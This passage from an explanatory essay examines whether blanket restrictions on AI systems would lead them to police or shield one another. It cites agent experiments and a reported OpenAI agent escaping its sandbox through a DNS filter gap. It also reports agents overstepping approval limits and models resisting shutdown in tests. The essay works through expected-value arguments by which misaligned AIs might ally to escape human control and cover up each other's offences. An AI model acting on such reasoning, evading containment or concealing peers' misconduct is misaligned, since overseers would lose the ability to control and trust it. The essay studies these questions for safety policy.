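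In one of Chen's tests, another group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This did not generally increase favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o but fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to leave their own group, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent left, as did 30–72% of agents in several other models. Most of those who left joined the neutral group. But nobody in the attacked group had committed an offence first, so its members had no offender to restrain or shield.

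In another test, a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. They also gave the cheater no points, but treated the rest of their group about the same as before. Several models were more lenient towards the cheater than towards an outsider who had done the same, which is the opposite of a black sheep effect. Agents were less likely to disavow the cheater when the other members excused the cheating. The share that did fell to 44% in GPT-4.1 and 8% in o3.

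Only 12% of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Claude Opus 5.5 agents gave up points to disavow the cheat publicly, although both models usually reported a cheating teammate to the user in the coding experiment. Whether a model seems to police its peers can therefore depend on whether researchers count reports to a user or public disavowals that require giving up points.

### Penalties on AI agents

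Researchers have also let language models punish each other in public goods games. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four could pay to punish members after seeing what each had contributed. The option to punish did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Agents that received more punishment did not punish others more in the next round, so there was little sign of retaliation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which models chose each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride. In both games, the members punished individuals, and no outsider penalised the group.

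*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) contains the closest existing test of a collective penalty. Pairs of agents worked on separate tasks in shared software, and a reviewer was supposed to approve any change that one needed from the other. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often did each other favours without approval, and some of these favours broke another team's work. In one version, the researchers warned that everyone in the agents' shared channel would lose points for such damage. With this warning, the share of GPT-6 Luna agents' favours that caused damage fell from 43.9% to 24.1% on the riskier tasks.

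The shared penalty may not have caused the reduction. Automatic feedback about the damage, without a penalty, reduced the share to 25.5% in one version and 20.7% in another. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment with people, simply stating a limit on cheating likewise worked better than a collective penalty. Choudhury and colleagues did not test a penalty on the responsible agent alone, or measure whether agents restrained or reported each other.

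No published experiment appears to have penalised a group of AI agents for one agent's offence and then measured whether the others restrained the offender or shielded it. The peer-preservation tests did not measure this, because the peer faced shutdown for its own poor results or because of a company decision, and the model under test was not punished for anything the peer had done. Under a collective penalty, a model that protects a friendly peer when it has nothing to lose might report the same peer if the peer's conduct could get them both shut down, or it might protect it anyway.

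Researchers could test this by having one agent commit the same offence in many groups and varying whether the penalty falls on nobody, the offender or everyone. The other agents would need to be able to stop, report or cover for the offender. Groups containing only copies of one model could give misleading results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that in such groups, a model that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule.

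## Whether blanket restrictions on AI would unite or divide AI systems

In September 2026, OpenAI restricted all its most capable models because of what one of them had done. OpenAI had set an AI agent to search a stored copy of the web during training. On 20 September, the agent found a gap in the filter for the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

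OpenAI wanted to close the gap, not to punish anyone, and the pause did not cover its less capable models or those of other companies. A blanket response would go much further, restricting AI systems in general because of what one or a few of them did. Nobody appears to have measured whether OpenAI's models treated each other differently after the pause, so the arguments about what a blanket response would do are mostly theoretical, and they support opposite conclusions.

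### The argument that a shared restriction unites AI systems

Misaligned AI systems, which have goals that people do not want them to have, need not share any goals with each other. One might try to increase a company's profits by any means, while another tries to gather computing power for its own projects. But if people would shut both down when either commits an offence, both have an interest in preventing the shutdown.

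Suppose two AI systems each value achieving their own goal at 100, and value being shut down or seeing the other succeed at 0. If they work together, they have a 10% chance of escaping human control, after which they would toss a coin to decide whose goal to pursue. Each therefore has a 5% chance of achieving its goal, which gives cooperation an expected value of 5, compared with 0 for certain shutdown. Cooperation would offer them nothing only if each considered the other's success as bad as its own would be good.

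*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why people who face a common threat gain by uniting, and why whoever threatens them gains by dividing them. The paper is about people threatened by AI companies. If the same logic holds with the roles reversed, people who threatened every AI system at once would give up the advantage of dividing those systems.

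In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain why a misaligned system might resist people. They consider artificial general intelligence, which would be at least as capable as humans and able to carry out long plans. If such a system shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can foresee this, and it cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off. In their model, people and AI systems each do best by trying to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace. A blanket response would extend the threat to the system that shares 80% of its owner's goals, which would otherwise have much less to fear.

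Rival systems would also have to trust each other enough to cooperate. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they could, because they would communicate faster and more precisely with each other than with people. It compares them to two colonial powers that hate each other. A local tribe tries to play them off against each other, but the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so they can always make each other a better offer. The comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, because colonial powers often did ally with local people. Britain and France, for example, each had Native American allies when they fought each other in North America in the eighteenth century.

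One reply to the essay predicts two coalitions, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Systems that partly share human goals would side with people, and the rest would ally against them. Blanket restrictions would make the first coalition less attractive, because a system would gain no safety by joining it.

The argument for solidarity therefore holds only if AI systems want something the restriction would prevent, see the restriction coming, and can cooperate against it with some chance of success. Today's models may not meet these conditions, but the argument could become stronger as models improve, because more capable systems would be more likely to succeed.

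### The argument that it makes them watch each other

The opposing argument also starts from the systems' shared fate. If one system's offence would get all of them restricted, each has a reason to stop it or report it. AI systems might be better at this than people, since they can read another system's records in seconds. This argument also assumes that the systems want to avoid restriction. It further assumes that they know who the offender is, can act, and would be spared the penalty if they did.

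Some proposals for using AI systems to check each other rely on a different mechanism from this view, although they look like support for it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can readily prevent collusion between AI systems that answer questions. In an excerpt reproduced in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he says that collusion tends to become harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge and situations, and as their roles become more adversarial. For example, systems could serve as auditors, competitors, or testers that attack the others to find weaknesses. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a similar proposal for a varied ecosystem of AI systems that correct one another.

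These proposals work by giving systems different interests. A blanket response gives them a shared interest, which could weaken the kind of arrangement Drexler recommends. Suppose a company rewards an auditing system for finding misconduct by other systems, but will shut down all of them, including the auditor, if the auditor finds anything serious. The auditor then has a reason to overlook the worst offences.

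The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would act as a class. According to *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he expects developers to make AI systems that think and act roughly like people, to fit jobs designed for people. Laws and social pressure would then restrain these systems as they do humans. Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI systems legal rights, also objects to the assumption that they would naturally side with each other against people. On this view, a bank's AI system might have more in common with the bank than with a rival bank's AI system.

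If Hanson and Barnett are right, AI systems have no solidarity for blanket restrictions to strengthen. But laws usually restrain people by punishing those who break them, and a rule that restricted every AI system because it is an AI system would give the systems a common interest they might not otherwise have. *Why not wait on AI risk* quotes a reply to Hanson arguing that groups of AI systems might welcome human partners at first, but that these alliances might not last because people would become more of a burden than a help as the systems gained power.

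### Five systems under three rules

Whether a blanket restriction leads AI systems to police each other or to unite depends heavily on the rule that people announce. Suppose a company uses five AI systems, and one of them, known to the others as E, has copied confidential files to an outside server. The company knows that one of the five did it but not which one.

Staying in use is worth 10 to each system, and being shut down is worth 0. Reporting E lowers a system's payoff by 1, for the effort and the risk of reprisal. Helping E cover up also lowers it by 1, and leaves the helper with a 20% chance of staying in use. The table shows the expected payoff of each choice for one of the other four systems if the remaining three don't report E.

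| Choice | All are shut down whatever they do | All are restricted unless one reports the offender | Only the offender and its helpers are restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report E | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Help E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the company will shut down all five systems whatever they do, helping E is the best choice and reporting it is the worst, because a system that reports loses something and gains nothing. If a report would save the other four, reporting is by far the best choice. If the company restricts only E and its helpers, the others do best to do nothing. They have no reason to protect E, and they won't report it unless the company offers a reward worth more than 1 or has trained them to report.

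The results change if the company has not noticed the offence. If the company shuts down every system after any offence, a system that reports E causes its own shutdown. Its payoff would fall from 10 to −1 if the company would never have found out otherwise. The company would therefore hear less about misconduct, and could mistake the silence for good behaviour.

The rule that rewards a report also has a weakness, because each system would prefer that another do the reporting. If the four systems decide independently and are equally likely to report, each reports with a probability of about 54% in equilibrium, and the chance that nobody does is about 5%. That problem is small compared with distrust. If the systems put the probability that the company will keep its promise to spare them at p, reporting is worth 10p − 1 and helping E is worth 10 × 0.2 − 1, so a system does better to report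 only if p is above 20%.

Because reporting and helping with the cover-up are equally burdensome here, the choice depends on whether the company is more likely to keep its promise than the cover-up is to succeed. If more capable systems had a 60% chance of a successful cover-up, they would report only if they were more than 60% confident that the company would keep its promise. The same rule could therefore lead today's systems to police each other and later ones to cover for each other, unless people became more trustworthy in the meantime.

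### Whether AI systems would care

All of these results assume that the systems want to stay in use, because a threat cannot influence a system that does not care about it. Caring in this sense does not require feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at the research organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that it is enough for the systems to respond to incentives. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but the staged scenarios may have encouraged them to. It is safest to assume that models differ, and that the same model may act as if it cared in one situation but not in another.

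Anyone who hopes to use collective threats to make AI systems police each other faces a dilemma. Developers generally want a model to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. But the more successfully they train a model to accept shutdown, the less reason it has to police other systems to avoid a blanket restriction. To strengthen that reason, they would have to make the model value its own continuation, which would also give it more reason to resist them. Training models directly to report misconduct would be safer.

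### Spotting the offender

The medieval towns and lending groups that policed themselves usually knew which member had broken the rules. AI systems that work as a team can often know this too, because they share files and messages. But copies that work separately have almost no chance of noticing each other's offences.

A copy of an AI model might be able to guess what another copy would do, since both have the same training, but it couldn't tell from this whether somebody had given the other copy malicious instructions or broken into its computer. Shared training can also give copies the same blind spots. If a model doesn't recognise some action as an offence, a million copies of it won't either, whereas in a village of a thousand people somebody would probably object.

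It can also be unclear who the offender is. A fan who lights a flare is still the same person the next day and can be held responsible. When an AI agent hacks a website, the offender could be the instance that did it, the model it runs on, or the model combined with certain instructions and tools. The instance may have ended long before anyone investigates. A witness could report what happened and which model did it, but there might be nobody left to restrain.

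### Acting on what they know

Most AI systems cannot punish a cheat as people do, by refusing to trade with him or expelling him from their town, because they don't choose whom they work with and may never meet the same instance twice. The punishments in Fearon and Laitin's model work because the group will meet the offender again, so they would have little effect on an agent that exists for an hour.

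Reporting to a human is easier, since it takes only one message and someone to read it. Developers could also give agents the power to stop each other's work, but this would be dangerous if some agents were misaligned. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, badly behaved agents got many good ones removed by filing false reports. Agents that can disable each other could also disable a system that people use to monitor them. Even an honest agent may copy a team that already hides its mistakes, no matter how much it could lose.

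### Escaping the penalty

A collective penalty encourages members to police each other only if doing so can spare them the penalty. OpenAI's pause gave the models no such opportunity, because its length did not depend on their conduct. According to IANS, it was to last until the company had confirmed that it had fixed the gap and had tested the system further. That was reasonable, since the weakness was in OpenAI's network and other models could have used it too. But a model that cared about being paused would have gained nothing by reporting another.

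If one copy of a model offends because of something it learned in training, the other copies probably learned it too, so people have good reason to restrict all of them, even if one reported the offence. Unlike a human witness, the copy that reported it often can't show that it is different from the offender, because their training was identical. It can do so only if the offence had another cause, such as a malicious instruction that the other copies never received.

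Copies might also be willing to sacrifice each other. If all five systems in the example were copies working for the same goal, and four could achieve it as well as five, E would lose little by turning itself in to save the others. Few human offenders would give themselves up so easily. People who saw a confession or a report might conclude that the group was policing itself, when the remaining copies were protecting a shared plan.

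The number of systems also matters. Among many thousands of agents, an agent that stops one offender may well lose its access anyway because of another offender. Similarly, fear of spiraling conflict fails to keep the peace in a large population.

### Promises that AI systems could believe

A system also has to believe that people will spare it if it acts. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in proposals for deals with misaligned AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers systems that are misaligned but too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People could offer to pay such a system to help prevent a takeover by later, more dangerous systems. Since it expects to fail if it tries to take over alone, even a modest payment might be worth more to it than trying.

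The system would have to work first and trust people to keep their side of the deal later. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that they will, they must offer four times as much to make the deal as attractive as one it fully trusts. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, suggests that people could promise to help such systems with whatever harmless things they want in the long term. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check, so that less depends on a distant promise.

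AI systems have good reasons to doubt what people tell them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that researchers routinely lie to models in safety tests, and that developers control much of what a model sees and believes. A model cannot easily tell whether an offer to spare it in exchange for a report is another test. In *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden proposes that developers should decide in advance which situations matter most for honest deals, and then never deceive a model in those situations or make it falsely think it is in one. Researchers could still deceive models in other tests.

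This might help only if models learned about the policy and had evidence that the company followed it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies theories of war between states to conflict between people and AGI. He argues that both sides would also struggle to judge each other's strength and make lasting promises. A promise that suits both sides today may no longer suit one of them once AI systems are much more powerful.

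A blanket response could make these promises harder to believe. If a company promised to spare systems that reported misconduct and then shut them all down after the next incident, later models could learn about it from news reports in their training data. To avoid this while keeping the power to pause its systems, a company could promise that a system that reports an offence will return to use once an investigation clears it, or will get some other reward even if it never returns. The system would then have less to lose by reporting.

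### Having something to lose

Merchants in Lucca obeyed their town's court because they wanted to keep trading, but an AI system may expect to lose everything soon whether or not it obeys. Salib and Goldstein argue that people cannot control AGI simply by imposing legal duties on it and threatening sanctions. A misaligned system already expects its owner to turn it off, so the threat of further sanctions would do little to deter it.

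The same problem arises sooner for an instance that exists only for one conversation. If it cared only about its own future, a ban that started tomorrow would not affect it. It would have something to lose only if it also cared about later copies, the model's reputation or a goal that continued after the conversation ended. Human members of a group also care about things beyond their own lives, but they seldom face a choice in which they have no personal future.

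Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGI systems more to lose by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system might, for example, provide a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power. They argue that many small trades would make peace more valuable to both sides than trying to destroy the other. A right not to be shut down would not be enough by itself, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and any security it gave the systems would leave people worse off.

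In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett makes a related proposal to give AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the legal rights of adult humans. Barnett acknowledges that giving systems rights in response to signs of misalignment seems risky. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would leave many ways for a catastrophic conflict to start. AIs could use their property to fund resistance as well as trade, and it is unclear which of a million identical copies would own it.

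These proposals would encourage AI systems to police each other only if each system could lose its property for its own offences but not for another's. If people suspended the rights of all AI systems after one system's offence, each system would have something to lose but could not protect it by behaving well. This could be worse than never granting them rights, because the systems would now share a strong interest in preventing the next suspension.

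### Penalties on developers

A restriction can matter to a company even if it doesn't matter to its models. When OpenAI paused its models, the company lost research time. If a law halted every developer's models, the other companies would lose time too, even if they had done nothing wrong. This would be collective punishment of companies, and the evidence on human groups applies to companies much more directly than to AI systems.

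AI companies meet several of the conditions for policing each other. They last for years, have a lot of money at stake, and can retrain their models to change how they behave. Medieval European merchants resemble a group of AI companies more than a group of AI systems. A company that feared an industry-wide ban might share safety methods with its rivals or report a careless competitor. Companies might also unite, for instance by lobbying together against the ban or agreeing to keep incidents quiet.

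A company that pauses voluntarily risks falling behind competitors that do not. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its upcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. A restriction on all companies would remove the advantage of not pausing, but it would also penalise a company whose safeguards had worked.

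Penalties for developers, like penalties for AI systems, can discourage disclosure. Outsiders learn about many incidents because companies disclose them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had previously published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and a framework for disclosing such incidents. If every disclosure led to a ban on the whole industry, companies would have a strong reason to investigate and publish less. Outside evaluators can find some incidents themselves. One evaluator, Transluce, said that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. But outsiders see little of what happens inside a company's training runs.

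A penalty for developers can still affect AI systems through training. If a company fears a fine and so trains its models to report misconduct, the models may do so without knowing or caring about the fine. This seems a more dependable way to get models to police each other than threatening them. It also gives them no new reason to unite, unless they have goals that the training threatens.

### When nobody can tell which systems are safe

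The strongest reason for a broad restriction is uncertainty about which AI systems are dangerous, not the hope that they will police each other. Suppose one of a company's five systems is dangerous and nobody knows which. Each system provides a benefit worth 10 a week, and the dangerous one would cause harm worth 100 a week. Each system has a 20% chance of being the dangerous one, so its expected harm is 20 a week, which is more than its benefit. The company should pause all five, although four are safe. If tests later reduced the chance that a particular system was dangerous to below 10%, that system would be worth putting back into use.

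Aviation regulators reason similarly. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, countries around the world grounded every aircraft of that type in March 2019 because all of them might have had the same fault. There is even more reason to suspect a shared fault in copies of one AI model. Unlike people, a model that does not care about being restricted suffers no injustice and has no motive to retaliate.

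OpenAI's experience supports some caution of this kind. The company said its safety case for the training run had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, which turned out to be wrong. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL. Restricting only the model that escaped would have left other models in an environment the company did not fully understand.

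In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind with their most advanced models, without waiting for an offence. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, though OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Such a rule covers every system but does not make one system's future depend on another's conduct, so a system that cared about its future would have little reason to hide another's offence.

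A company that pauses all its AI systems after an incident can still give each safe system a reason to cooperate with the investigation if it restores systems one at a time as it clears them. A misaligned system has a reason to behave well only while people are testing it, so the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the system says about itself, such as records of its past actions. The company would also need to check any report from one system about another, since a dangerous system could win its release by accusing a safe one.
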